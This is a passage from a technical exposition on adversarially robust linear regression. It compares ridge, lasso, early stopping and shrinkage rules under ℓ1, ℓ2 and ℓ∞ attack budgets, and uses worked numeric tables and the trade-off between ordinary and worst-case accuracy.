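δ₁ = c√(β*ᵀβ* / β*ᵀΣ⁻¹β*) and δ₂ = (1/c)√(β*ᵀΣ²β* / β*ᵀΣβ*).

- If δ ≤ δ₁, then λ = 0 and the true coefficients are best.
- If δ₁ < δ < δ₂, the equation for λ has exactly one positive solution, and this gives the best coefficients.
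- If δ ≥ δ₂, then λ is infinite and the best coefficients are all zero.

For a single feature of variance v, the thresholds are c√v and √v/c, so they scale with the feature's standard deviation. With several features, the thresholds combine those of the individual features. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25, and β* = (1, 1), the thresholds are δ₁ ≈ 0.55 and δ₂ ≈ 2.44. On its own, the first feature would have thresholds of 1.60 and 2.51, and the second 0.40 and 0.63. Between δ₁ and δ₂, the best coefficients change as follows.

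| δ | Best λ | Best coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.55 | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 0.85 | 0.25 | (0.94, 0.50) |
| 1.35 | 1 | (0.80, 0.20) |
| 1.86 | 4 | (0.50, 0.06) |
| 2.44 and above | infinite | (0, 0) |

At δ = 1.35, the best coefficients have a risk of 2.58, compared with 3.67 for the true coefficients and 4.25 for the zero model. Multiplying both true coefficients by a common factor s lowers the risk only to 3.50, at s = 0.68, so most of the improvement comes from shrinking the two coefficients unequally.

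Shrinkage should begin just above δ₁, where the most useful change to β* is in the direction −Σ⁻¹β*. When the features are uncorrelated, this shrinks each coefficient at a rate proportional to its value divided by the variance of its feature. In the example, the second coefficient initially falls 16 times as fast as the first.

In simulations by Xing and colleagues, the fitted robust coefficients were almost zero once δ passed about 1.9, close to the upper threshold of δ₂ = 1.86 from the formula. The simulations used two correlated features with variances 1 and 2 and covariance 0.5, true coefficients of 1 and 2, and 1,000 samples per run.

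A larger example from the same paper has 300 correlated features, ten of them with nonzero coefficients, and ‖β*‖ = 1. The zero model has a risk of 1.89. At δ = 0.5, the best ridge solution has the same risk as the true coefficients, 0.25. At δ = 1, its risk is 0.78, compared with 1 for the true coefficients. At δ = 2, the true coefficients have a risk of 4, much worse than the zero model, while the best ridge solution has a risk of 1.31, still well below both.

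With noisy labels the ridge form survives and the lower threshold vanishes, for the same reason as with equal variances. The slope comparison at β = 0 gives the upper threshold:

δ = ‖Σβ*‖/(c√(β*ᵀΣβ* + σ²)).

Xing and colleagues don't derive this version, which reduces to their δ₂ when σ = 0. The vector Σβ* holds each feature's covariance with the label, and the square root is the label's standard deviation. If every feature has variance one, dividing the length of Σβ* by the square root gives the length of the vector of correlations between the features and the label, whether or not the features are correlated with each other. If ten features each have a correlation of 0.3 with the label, that length is 0.95, and zero becomes the best prediction at δ ≈ 1.19.

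### Stopping gradient descent early

Ridge regression is not the only way to shrink low-variance features more than high-variance ones. *Robust Linear Regression* analyses gradient descent on the standard risk, starting from β = 0. With very small steps, the coefficients after time t, the number of steps times the step size, are

β(t) = (I − exp(−tΣ))β*.

At stopping time t, the coefficient of a feature with variance v has reached a share 1 − exp(−tv) of its true value, so the coefficients of high-variance features approach their true values faster. If Σ = I, all the coefficients grow by the same factor, so some stopping time gives exactly the best s. For example, t ≈ 0.73 gives s = 0.52. For other covariance matrices, Scetbon and Dohmatob prove that the best stopping time brings the noise-free adversarial risk to within a factor of 1.69 of the optimum.

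The gap can be much smaller. In the example with variances 4 and 0.25 and δ = 1.35, stopping at t = 0.4 gives coefficients of about (0.80, 0.10) and a risk of 2.61, about 1% above the optimum. Running gradient descent to convergence gives the true coefficients and a risk of 3.67. As the attack gets stronger, the extra risk from not stopping early grows without limit, because the risk of the true coefficients increases with δ² while the zero model's risk stays the same.

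### A simple rule: λ = δ²

The exact λ depends on β*, Σ and, with noisy labels, σ², and an analyst has to solve an equation to find it. Dohmatob and Scetbon (2024), in *Precise Accuracy / Robustness Tradeoffs in Regression*, propose setting λ = δ² instead. Their coefficients minimise

(β − β*)ᵀΣ(β − β*) + δ²‖β‖²,

where ‖β‖ is the dual norm for the attack. They prove that the result is optimal up to a constant factor for any attack norm and any Σ, with or without label noise. Only for ℓ2 attacks is it a ridge solution.

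Adding σ² to the expression above gives R + δ²‖β‖², the sum in the bound that leaves out the cross term. For Gaussian errors, minimising it therefore gives a risk at most 1 + c ≈ 1.80 times the lowest possible risk.

A rule can be accurate to within that constant factor and still be wrong about whether to shrink at all. The table shows the adversarial risk for ℓ2 attacks on uncorrelated features of variance one, with ‖β*‖ = 1. In this setting, the rule gives s = 1/(1 + δ²).

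| δ | s under the rule | No noise: rule | No noise: best | σ = 1: rule | σ = 1: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 1.85 | 1.76 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.39 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 1.31 | 1.00 | 2.62 | 2.00 |

At δ = 0.5 without noise, the rule shrinks the coefficients by a fifth although no shrinkage is best, and its risk is 31% above the optimum. With σ = 1, the best factor is 0.52, so the rule shrinks too little, but its risk is still below the unshrunk risk of 2.05. At δ = 2, the zero model is best with or without noise, but the rule never shrinks the coefficients all the way to zero because δ² is always finite. Without noise, the rule's risk is at most about 34% above the optimum at any attack strength.

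The rule also scales incorrectly with δ when attacks are weak and labels are noisy. The best λ in this case is about cδσ/‖β*‖, which is proportional to δ, while the rule's λ is proportional to δ². For δ = 0.1 and ‖β*‖ = σ = 1, the best λ is 0.09 and the rule gives 0.01. The risk is nearly the same, at 1.168 under the rule and 1.162 at the best λ, but an analyst who wants the right amount of shrinkage still needs to solve the equation.

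When the features have equal variances, being optimal up to a constant is a weak recommendation. Dohmatob and Scetbon show that β* itself is then optimal up to a constant for δ ≤ 1, as is the zero model for δ ≥ 1. In the worked case with ‖β*‖ = σ = 1, the best shrinkage factor lowers the risk by at most about 13% compared with the better of these two models.

Unequal variances are what make the rule valuable. For ℓ2 attacks, Dohmatob and Scetbon write the minimum of the simplified risk as a sum over the principal directions of Σ. A direction with variance v and true coefficient b contributes

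δ²vb²/(v + δ²).

If v is much larger than δ², this is about δ²b², the error the attack adds when the coefficient is left at full size. If v is much smaller than δ², it is about vb², the error from dropping the direction. The rule thus keeps directions whose standard deviation is well above δ and discards those with a standard deviation well below it.

In this example, one feature has variance 1, 100 others each have variance 0.0001, and all are uncorrelated. Every true coefficient is 1, the labels have no noise, and the attack has δ = 0.1. The 100 small features supply 1% of the signal's variance but 99% of ‖β*‖². The true coefficients and the zero model both have an adversarial risk of 1.01. Multiplying every true coefficient by 0.5, the best common factor, lowers the risk to 0.91. The rule sets λ = 0.01, which multiplies the first coefficient by 0.99 and the others by about 0.01, giving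 a risk of 0.036.

For ℓ2 attacks, Dohmatob and Scetbon summarise the difference by the ratio ‖Σβ*‖‖β*‖/(β*ᵀΣβ*). It equals 1 when all the variances are equal, about 1.3 in the example with variances 4 and 0.25, and about 10 here. The better of β* and zero is optimal up to a constant factor when the ratio is small. Both can be far from the optimum when it is large, and the analyst then has to shrink some directions much more than others.

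## Matching the shrinkage to the kind of attack

When features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the best defence against an ℓ2 attack multiplies every true coefficient by the same factor. This result is specific to the ℓ2 norm. An ℓ∞ adversary can change the prediction in proportion to the sum of the absolute coefficients, and an ℓ1 adversary can change it in proportion to the largest absolute coefficient. The protection gained for a given loss of fit therefore depends on which coefficients shrink.

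With Gaussian errors, the adversarial risk depends on β only through the standard risk R and the dual norm ‖β‖, and it increases with both. The best coefficients therefore have the lowest standard risk of all vectors whose dual norm is no larger than theirs. Such vectors minimise

(β − β*)ᵀΣ(β − β*) + λ‖β‖²

for some λ. The attack norm determines the form of the solution, while the budget and the noise affect only λ. The exact equation for λ in the previous section still holds if A = √R/‖β‖ uses the dual norm, and λ = δ² is still a rough substitute.

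### Scaling, subtracting and capping

When the features are uncorrelated with variance one and the coefficients are positive (negative ones behave symmetrically), lowering βᵢ by a tiny amount h raises the first term by 2(β*ᵢ − βᵢ)h. The best coefficients balance this increase against the decrease in the penalty, and the size of that decrease depends on the norm.

- For an ℓ2 attack, the penalty falls by 2λβᵢh. The gap between β*ᵢ and βᵢ is then λβᵢ, so every coefficient is its true value divided by 1 + λ.
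- For an ℓ∞ attack, ‖β‖₁ falls by h whichever coefficient moves, so the penalty falls by 2λ‖β‖₁h. Every surviving coefficient is therefore below its true value by the same amount, t = λ‖β‖₁, and any coefficient whose true value is at most t becomes zero.
- For an ℓ1 attack, the penalty falls only if the largest coefficient does. Coefficients above some cap M drop to M and the rest keep their true values. The total amount cut off equals λM.

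The subtraction rule is usually called soft-thresholding, as in *Lecture Notes* (2026) on convex optimisation. Dohmatob and Scetbon derive it for ℓ∞ attacks. The capping rule also appears in *Approximation of the Proximal Operator of the ℓ∞ Norm* (2024), where the penalty is the norm itself instead of its square. This changes the cap for a given λ but not the form of the solution. Similarly, a lasso penalty of 2t‖β‖₁ gives soft-thresholding by t.

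Suppose β* = (4, 3, 1) and λ = 0.5. Scaling gives (2.67, 2, 0.67). Subtracting t = 1.75 gives (2.25, 1.25, 0), and t is half of the new sum, 3.5. Capping at 2.8 gives (2.8, 2.8, 1), which removes 1.2 + 0.2 = 1.4, half of the cap. The table shows the simplified risk ‖β − β*‖₂² + λ‖β‖², which omits the cross term and the label noise, for each set of coefficients under each attack. The budget is δ = √0.5 ≈ 0.71.

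| Coefficients | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack | ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| True: (4, 3, 1) | 13.0 | 32.0 | 8.0 |
| Scaled: (2.67, 2, 0.67) | 8.7 | 17.1 | 6.4 |
| Subtracted: (2.25, 1.25, 0) | 10.4 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Capped: (2.8, 2.8, 1) | 9.8 | 23.3 | 5.4 |

The wrong kind of shrinkage can increase the risk. Under an ℓ1 attack, the soft-thresholded coefficients have a simplified risk of 9.7, compared with 8.0 for the true coefficients. With the cross term included and no label noise, the risks are 16.4 and 8.0. Soft-thresholding removes small coefficients that an ℓ1 adversary would not have used, so it loses signal without reducing the harm from the attack.

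The two non-Euclidean attacks call for opposite changes to the model. When the adversary can change every feature slightly at once, it is best to rely on a few strong features. When the adversary has to divide a single budget among the features, it is better to spread the weight so that no single feature matters too much.

One formula covers all three rules. *First order algorithms in variational image processing* (2014) shows that penalising a vector's norm subtracts the vector's nearest point in a ball of the dual norm, so here the part removed from β* has size λ‖β‖ in the attack's norm. In the example, the ℓ∞ rule removes (1.75, 1.75, 1), whose largest entry is 1.75, and the ℓ1 rule removes (1.2, 0.2, 0), whose entries add up to 1.4.

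### When the form of the shrinkage matters

If all the true coefficients are equal, the three rules give the same set of solutions, because subtracting the same amount from equal numbers has the same effect as scaling or capping them. The choice of rule matters when the coefficients are very unequal.

Dohmatob and Scetbon analyse an example with uncorrelated, unit-variance features and true coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3, ..., 1/p. The squared ℓ2 norm of the coefficients stays below 1.65 for any number of features, but their ℓ1 norm grows like log p. They prove that if the ℓ∞ attack budget shrinks in proportion to 1/log p and the noise vanishes, the lowest achievable risk tends to zero as p grows, but the risk of the true coefficients does not.

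Their simulation uses 400 features. For that number, a budget of δ = 0.17 and no label noise, the risk formula gives the following values:

| Coefficients | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|
| All zero | 1.64 |
| True | 1.25 |
| True × 0.83 (the best common factor) | 1.23 |
| True − 0.06, stopping at zero | 0.51 |

Soft-thresholding more than halves the risk by keeping only the 16 largest coefficients, while scaling barely reduces it. Since the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances, ridge regression with unlimited data can only scale all the coefficients by the same factor, so no penalty would bring the risk below 1.23.

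The previous section used a ratio to tell when the better of β* and zero is close to optimal against ℓ2 attacks. Dohmatob and Scetbon's general version measures Σβ* in the attack's norm and β* in the dual norm. For features like these and either an ℓ∞ or an ℓ1 attack, the ratio is

(largest |β*ᵢ|) × (sum of |β*ᵢ|) / (sum of β*ᵢ²).

It equals 1 when all the nonzero coefficients have the same size, and it is about 4 in the example with 400 features. When it is large, an analyst may gain a lot by matching the form of the shrinkage to the attack.

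The attack norm also changes the budget at which zero becomes the best prediction. The previous section's formula for ℓ2 attacks, ‖Σβ*‖/(c√(β*ᵀΣβ* + σ²)), applies to other attacks if the numerator uses the attack's norm. For features of variance one, this budget is the largest absolute correlation with the label divided by c for an ℓ∞ attack, and the sum of the absolute correlations divided by c for an ℓ1 attack. With ten features that each have a correlation of 0.3 with the label, the budgets are 0.38 for ℓ∞, 1.19 for ℓ2 and 3.76 for ℓ1.

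If the features are uncorrelated but have different variances, the right adjustment for an ℓ∞ attack is still subtraction, but the amount differs by feature. The coefficient of a feature with variance v shrinks by t/v, and becomes zero if v|β*ᵢ|, the feature's absolute covariance with the label, is at most t. Dohmatob and Scetbon's printed formula applies the threshold to vβ*ᵢ but omits the final division by v, so it gives the right coefficients only when v = 1. The features it drops are still the correct ones.

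The link between attack and penalty doesn't depend on giving every example the same budget. Stefansson and colleagues let the adversary divide the budget unevenly among the training examples, provided that its root-mean-square value is at most δ. The adversary then spends most on the examples with the largest errors, and the worst-case average over the training data is exactly

(√(mean squared error) + δ‖β‖)².

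For ℓ∞ changes, minimising this expression is the same as fitting the square-root lasso, which adds an ℓ1 penalty to the root of the mean squared error. For linear classifiers, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) likewise found in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* that penalising the dual norm can improve both robustness and accuracy.

### Many weak features

A model that combines many weak features can be nearly perfect on unaltered inputs and still fail under an ℓ∞ attack. Ribeiro and Schön adapt a classification example from Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is Gaussian with mean zero and variance one. Given y, the m features are independent Gaussians, each with mean y/√m and variance 1/m. The model gives every feature a coefficient of 1/√m.

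The prediction then equals y plus noise of variance 1/m, because the errors in the individual features largely cancel, so the standard risk is 1/m and tends to zero as m grows. (Ribeiro and Schön call these coefficients optimal, but multiplying them by m/(m + 1) would reduce the risk slightly further, to 1/(m + 1).) The ℓ2 norm of the coefficients is 1 for every m, but their ℓ1 norm is m × 1/√m = √m.

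For m = 100 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the adversary can move the prediction by 0.1 × 10 = 1, which is one standard deviation of the label. The three terms of the worst-case risk add up to 0.01 + 0.16 + 1.00 = 1.17, compared with a risk of 0.01 without an attack. A model that always predicts zero has a risk of 1.

Halving the coefficients raises the standard risk to 0.25 and lowers the worst-case risk to 0.90, which is almost the lowest any linear model can achieve. Because the features are interchangeable and the risk is convex, some optimal model has equal coefficients. The best common factor is about 0.47, which also gives a worst-case risk of 0.90.

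Shrinkage achieves so little because the model cannot distinguish the attack from a genuine change in the label. A genuine rise of 1 in the label raises the mean of every feature by 1/√100 = 0.1. An adversary who adds 0.1 to every feature therefore produces an input that is indistinguishable from an unaltered input with a label one unit higher. A model could avoid being misled only by also responding less to genuine differences. At this budget, zero becomes the best prediction once there are 158 or more features.

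The same coefficients behave very differently under the other attacks. With δ = 0.1 throughout, the risks of the unshrunk model are:

| m | No attack | ℓ1 attack | ℓ2 attack | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.036 | 1.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 10.16 |

Under the ℓ∞ attack, the risk is 1/m + 2cδ + δ²m, which falls until m = 1/δ = 10 and then grows without limit. Each feature's mean and standard deviation are proportional to 1/√m, so the features get smaller as their number increases down the table. A fixed budget of 0.1 is 0.7 of a feature's standard deviation when m = 100 and 2.2 standard deviations when m = 1,000. Because the features change in size as well as number, the table does not imply that an analyst with 100 features should use only ten of them.

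### A budget means nothing without units

If every feature in the last example is multiplied by √m, each has mean y and variance 1 given the label. The model makes the same predictions with coefficients of 1/m, so the standard risk is still 1/m, but the ℓ1 norm of the coefficients is now 1 for every m. With m = 100 and δ = 0.1, the worst-case risk under an ℓ∞ attack falls from 1.17 to 0.036. As m grows, it approaches δ² = 0.01, whereas with the original features it rises without limit.

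The model hasn't become any safer, just as it wouldn't if we switched from metres to centimetres. The number 0.1 now stands for a tenth of the noise in each feature instead of all of it.

Anyone who studies what happens as features are added therefore has to decide how the budget should change with m. One way is to make the budget a fixed share of a typical input's size, but this depends on the norm used to measure the input. For m independent Gaussian features of variance one, the typical ℓ2 length is about √m. The typical largest entry grows only like √(log m) and is at most √(2 log 2m). Here are the budgets that equal 1% of each:

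| m | 1% of typical ℓ2 length | 1% of the bound on the largest entry |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.033 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.045 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.0 | 0.054 |

With 10,000 standardized features, a budget of 1 is reasonable for an ℓ2 attack, which has to divide it among the features and can change the input by only about 1% of its length. An ℓ∞ attack with the same budget can shift every feature by a full standard deviation, a change about as long as the input itself.

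Ribeiro and Schön report that the most extreme failures occur in this mismatched case, where the attack uses the ℓ∞ norm but its budget grows with the ℓ2 length of the input. They find the same mismatch, often implicit, in influential papers, including those by Tsipras and colleagues and by Goodfellow and colleagues. The weak-features example has it too, because the expected squared length of its input is 2 for every m. With 10,000 features, the largest entry of an input is typically about 0.05, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 is about twice that. Dohmatob and Scetbon compare the budget with the typical input in the attack's own norm, and by that standard this attack is not small.

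The mismatched case can still occur. The right units depend on what an attacker can do, and someone who can shift a sensor's reading by a tenth of a volt can do so however weak its signal is. Pixel values usually stay on a fixed scale at every resolution, so a fixed ℓ∞ budget is a natural choice for images, and the scaling introduces no factor of √m.

The lasso penalty also depends on the features' units. It penalises every coefficient at the same rate, which matches an ℓ∞ attack only if the adversary can change every feature by the same number of units. If the limit for feature i is δᵢ > 0, the analyst can divide each feature by its δᵢ before fitting. The limit is then 1 for every feature, and the ℓ1 norm of the new coefficients equals the largest possible change in the prediction. The usual practice of standardising the features to variance one matches the penalty to the attack only if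 the permitted changes are proportional to the standard deviations.

### Ridge and lasso under an ℓ∞ attack

Ridge regression penalises the ℓ2 norm, so it protects only indirectly against an ℓ∞ attack. Ribeiro and Schön tested how well this protection works as the number of features grows. In their simulated data, the label depends on a few hidden Gaussian factors plus some noise. Each of the m observed features is a noisy mixture of the same factors, so the factors can be estimated more accurately as m grows. The weak-features example is the special case with one hidden factor and no label noise.

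They fitted models to 100 training examples, increased m well beyond 100, and repeated each run six times. They divided the features by √m, which keeps the typical ℓ2 length of the input constant and creates the mismatch with an ℓ∞ attack. In this setting, the ℓ1 norm of the minimum-norm interpolator grows indefinitely as features are added. They tested whether shrinkage would stop this growth.

Under ridge regression, the ℓ1 norm kept growing with m at every penalty Ribeiro and Schön tried. Adversarial training against ℓ2 attacks gave similar curves up to a certain training budget. Above that budget, it set all the coefficients to zero for every m. With the lasso, the ℓ1 norm eventually fell towards zero, and adversarial training against ℓ∞ attacks behaved much like the lasso. They then set each penalty and training budget to 0.01 and attacked the models with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01. The risk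 of the lasso and of ℓ∞ adversarial training did not keep rising as m grew.

The weak-features example shows why. With unlimited data, ridge regression with penalty λ multiplies the coefficients of 1/√m by 1/(1 + 1/m + λ), which hardly changes once m is large. The ℓ1 norm therefore still grows like √m, only from a lower level. The lasso multiplies the coefficients by (1 − λ√m/2)/(1 + 1/m), or by zero if this is negative, so the same penalty shrinks them more as m grows. For λ = 0.01 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01, the results are:

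| m | Ridge factor | Ridge: worst-case risk | Lasso factor | Lasso: worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.035 | 0.94 | 0.038 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 40,000 | 0.99 | 3.96 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.99 | 98.2 | 0 | 1.00 |

The lasso stops the deterioration by shrinking all its coefficients to zero. From 40,000 features on, it predicts zero for every input, and its worst-case risk is the variance of the label. Ribeiro and Schön give a similar explanation for the lasso's behaviour in their simulation, where the scaling gives a small ℓ1 norm more and more priority over a close fit to the training data as m grows. A worst-case risk that levels off is therefore weak evidence of a useful model unless it levels off well below the risk of always predicting zero.

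The simulation shows that a fixed ridge penalty can fail to control the ℓ1 norm when there are many features and the attack doesn't weaken as more are added. Ribeiro and Schön varied the penalty, so this finding doesn't depend on a single value. The simulation is less informative about which method is better, because the risk comparison used 0.01 for both penalties without tuning either as m changed, and 0.01‖β‖₂² and 0.01‖β‖₁ don't represent equal amounts of shrinkage.

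A ridge penalty that grows with m would also stop the deterioration. In the weak-features example with m = 100 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, a ridge penalty of 0.99 halves the coefficients and gives a risk of 0.90, which is nearly optimal. Soft-thresholding has no advantage there because all the coefficients are equal. Its large advantage in the example with coefficients 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on comes from their unequal sizes, an effect the hidden-factor simulation wasn't designed to test.

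The result also depends on how the features are scaled. When Ribeiro and Schön divided the features by √(log m) instead of √m, the ℓ∞ risk of the minimum-norm interpolator stayed roughly constant as they added features, even without a penalty. To choose between ridge and lasso for protection against ℓ∞ attacks, an analyst therefore needs to know how large a change the adversary can make relative to each feature, and how unequal the true coefficients are likely to be.

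## What protection costs in ordinary accuracy

Shrinkage that protects against attacks usually moves the coefficients away from β*, which raises the standard risk. The loss of ordinary accuracy depends mainly on where the signal lies. If most of it lies in high-variance directions, the model can be well protected with only a small loss. In other problems, the model with the lowest worst-case error has almost no predictive power.

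### The trade-off curve

We can plot every coefficient vector as a point whose coordinates are its standard risk and its adversarial risk. For most vectors, some other vector is at least as good on both risks and better on one. The remaining points form the trade-off curve, which gives the lowest adversarial risk attainable at each level of standard risk.

Javanmard and colleagues trace the curve by minimising w·R(β) + R_adv(β) for every weight w ≥ 0. This finds the whole curve because both risks are convex. For ℓ2 attacks on uncorrelated features of variance one, the solution is again β* times a common factor s = 1/(1 + λ), where

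λ = (δ² + cδA)/(1 + w + cδ/A) and A = √R/‖β‖₂.

Setting w = 0 gives the model with the lowest adversarial risk, and a very large w gives β*. The table lists points on the curve for ‖β*‖₂ = σ = 1 and δ = 0.5. The last column shows how much the adversarial risk falls per unit of extra standard risk if the analyst shrinks the coefficients slightly further. This rate equals the weight w that selects the row.

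| s | Standard risk | Adversarial risk | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 | unlimited |
| 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.93 | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.09 | 1.80 | 0.7 |
| 0.6 | 1.16 | 1.77 | 0.2 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 | 0 |

Shrinking the coefficients by a fifth raises the standard risk by 4% and achieves about two thirds of the possible reduction in adversarial risk. Achieving the last third requires multiplying the coefficients by s = 0.52, which raises the standard risk by another 0.19. An analyst who expects only occasional attacks should therefore choose a factor well above 0.52. Reducing the factor below 0.52 increases both risks.

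The standard risk of the best protected model rises quickly with the strength of the attack, from 1.007 at δ = 0.1 to 1.05 at δ = 0.25 and 1.65 at δ = 0.75. Without label noise, β* would minimise both standard and adversarial risk for any δ below 0.80, so the trade-off curve would be a single point.

The curve also depends on the kind of guarantee the analyst wants. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) studies an adversary who shifts the distribution of test inputs, with a limit on how far the inputs move on average. If the limit applies to the root-mean-square change, the worst-case risk is (√R + δ‖β‖)², the same form that Stefansson and colleagues found for training data. In the example, shrinking the coefficients by a fifth lowers this risk from 2.25 to 2.02 while raising ordinary error by the same 4%.

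A weaker guarantee can remove the conflict between robustness and ordinary accuracy. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, considers "probabilistic robustness", which ignores the most damaging fraction ρ of the permitted changes. For linear regression with uncorrelated Gaussian features, the thesis shows that the gap between the probabilistically robust risk and the standard risk vanishes as the number of features grows, for any ρ > 0, while the gap for worst-case attacks does not.

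Random changes of length δ barely move the prediction when there are many features. With 10,000 features, δ = 0.5 and ρ = 1%, the true coefficients in the example have a risk of about 1.02, compared with 2.05 in the worst case. Almost all the ordinary accuracy lost to protection therefore comes from guarding against a tiny fraction of the permitted changes, but an informed attacker would choose those changes.

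### A threshold on the accuracy given up

Dohmatob and Scetbon prove an approximate version of the trade-off curve for every attack norm and every Σ. They measure lost accuracy by the excess standard risk as a share of the signal's variance:

(β − β*)ᵀΣ(β − β*) / (β*ᵀΣβ*).

This excess share is 0 for the true coefficients and 1 for the zero model. Their threshold is the excess share for the coefficients chosen by the rule λ = δ², which minimise (β − β*)ᵀΣ(β − β*) + δ²‖β‖².

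If the analyst can accept an excess share at or above the threshold, some acceptable model has an adversarial risk within a constant factor of the lowest possible. Dohmatob and Scetbon call this a "free lunch", because the analyst doesn't have to give up any more accuracy. If the analyst can accept only a smaller excess share, the same penalty with a smaller λ gives an adversarial risk within a constant factor of the lowest possible under that limit. This λ lies between 0 and δ² and makes the excess share equal to the limit.

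The proof works with the simplified risk R + δ²‖β‖². A limit on the excess risk has the same effect as multiplying the misfit term by 1 + t for some t ≥ 0, so the analyst minimises

(1 + t)(β − β*)ᵀΣ(β − β*) + δ²‖β‖².

Dividing by 1 + t gives the original problem with λ = δ²/(1 + t). A stricter limit on lost accuracy requires a larger t, and so a smaller λ. For Gaussian errors, the constant factor is again at most 1.80.

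For ℓ2 attacks on uncorrelated features of variance one, the threshold is (δ²/(1 + δ²))². At δ = 0.5 it is 0.04, which corresponds to s = 0.8 in the table. The exact adversarial risk keeps falling beyond that point, from 1.85 to 1.76, so we get protection without losing ordinary accuracy only if we ignore constant factors. Like the rule λ = δ², the theorem gives little information when the variances are equal, and is more useful when the true coefficients are many times worse than the best ones.

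### When the signal lies in low-variance directions

Dohmatob and Scetbon construct such problems with power laws. The i-th principal direction of Σ, in order of decreasing variance, has variance vᵢ = i^(−a), with a > 1, and squared true coefficient bᵢ² = i^(−g), with g ≥ 0. The exponents a and g are β and δ in the paper. A larger g makes the coefficients decay faster.

Direction i contributes vᵢbᵢ² = i^(−a−g) to the signal's variance, and the sum of these contributions stays finite however many directions there are. Direction i also adds bᵢ² = i^(−g) to ‖β*‖₂², which controls the damage from an ℓ2 attack. As the number of directions p grows, ‖β*‖₂² stays bounded if g > 1, grows like log p if g = 1, and grows like p^(1−g) if g < 1. When g ≤ 1, the low-variance directions therefore contribute little to accuracy but make the true model increasingly vulnerable to attack as p grows.

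A slow-decay case shows how large the effect can be. Take p = 10,000, a = 2 and g = 0, so the variances are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and every true coefficient is 1. Let δ = 0.1, which is about 8% of a typical input's length, and leave out label noise. The 9,900 directions with the lowest variances hold only 0.6% of the signal's variance but 99% of ‖β*‖₂². For ℓ2 attacks the exact trade-off curve consists of ridge solutions:

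| Excess share | Ridge penalty λ | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (true coefficients) | 0 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 0.000005 | 3.65 |
| 1% | 0.0004 | 0.51 |
| 4.8% | 0.01 | 0.27 |
| 100% (all zero) | infinite | 1.64 |

Giving up 4.8% of the signal lowers the worst-case risk from 100 to 0.27, which is almost exactly the minimum. A model that gives up only 0.1% still has a higher worst-case risk than predicting zero. When the share given up is small, the lowest achievable worst-case risk is roughly inversely proportional to it, so halving the share roughly doubles the risk.

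The 4.8% is the theorem's threshold because λ = δ² = 0.01. In general, if g < a + 1, the threshold on the excess share is proportional to δ^(2(1−θ)) for small δ, where θ = (1 − g)/a. (The paper's summary table gives this power for the square root of the excess share, but the proof gives it for the share itself.) Here the exponent is 1, so an attack half as strong requires giving up about half as much signal.

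If the true coefficients are instead 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on (g = 2), with everything else the same, the true model's adversarial risk is 0.016, within 1% of the lowest possible. The zero model's is 1.08. The most accurate model is now also nearly the most robust, because the low-variance directions have small coefficients and attacking them adds little error.

### What the simulations test

Dohmatob and Scetbon checked the power-law result in simulations with 10,000 features and ℓ2 attacks. They fitted ordinary least squares to samples of increasing size, with five runs for each setting. More data brought the fitted coefficients closer to β*. The fitted model's adversarial risk approached the lowest possible value for g > 1, but for g between 0 and 1 it approached the much higher risk of the true model. The pattern was the same with a = 1.4 instead of a = 2.

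A second set of simulations used 400 features, of which 10, 20 or all 400 had nonzero coefficients. Sample sizes ranged from 400 to 10,000, and the attacks were ℓ2 and ℓ∞. The adversarial risk of least squares again approached that of the true model.

The simulations used Gaussian data and calculated adversarial risk from the Gaussian formula rather than by attacking individual inputs. They therefore show that the theorems' approximations are good enough to reveal the predicted pattern, but not how often real data have slowly decaying coefficients.

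The paper's only evidence on that question is a calculation for two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and FashionMNIST (clothing). The calculation is for kernel regression, which is linear regression on a large set of features computed from each image. Cui and colleagues had earlier estimated how fast the variances and coefficients decay in this setting. Dohmatob and Scetbon use those estimates to calculate g = 0.038 for MNIST and g = 0.16 for FashionMNIST. Because both values are below 1, Dohmatob and Scetbon predict an unavoidable conflict between accuracy and robustness.

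They call this a "back-of-envelop calculation", and they did not attack any images. Small errors in the estimated exponents would not push g above 1, because g is below 1 whenever one of the exponents is below 0.5, and the estimates were 0.13 and 0.15. The assumptions are less secure. The theorem assumes that the kernel features are Gaussian and that the adversary can change them directly. A real attacker changes pixels, and many small changes to the kernel features don't correspond to any possible image. The calculation is a reason to test kernel models on attacked images, but it doesn't measure their robustness.

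### When the best protected model predicts almost nothing

A low adversarial risk is sometimes trivial to achieve. If the label hardly varies, a model that always predicts zero has a low risk under any attack. Dohmatob and Scetbon's sparse example has this problem.

In the example, the p features are uncorrelated, each with variance 1/p. The first m true coefficients are 1 and the rest are 0. The attack budget is about 1/√m for an ℓ2 attack or 1/m for an ℓ∞ attack, and the label noise vanishes. According to the theorem, the lowest adversarial risk tends to zero as p grows, but the adversarial risk of any model whose excess share stays below a fixed level does not. This seems to imply that robustness is achievable with some loss of accuracy.

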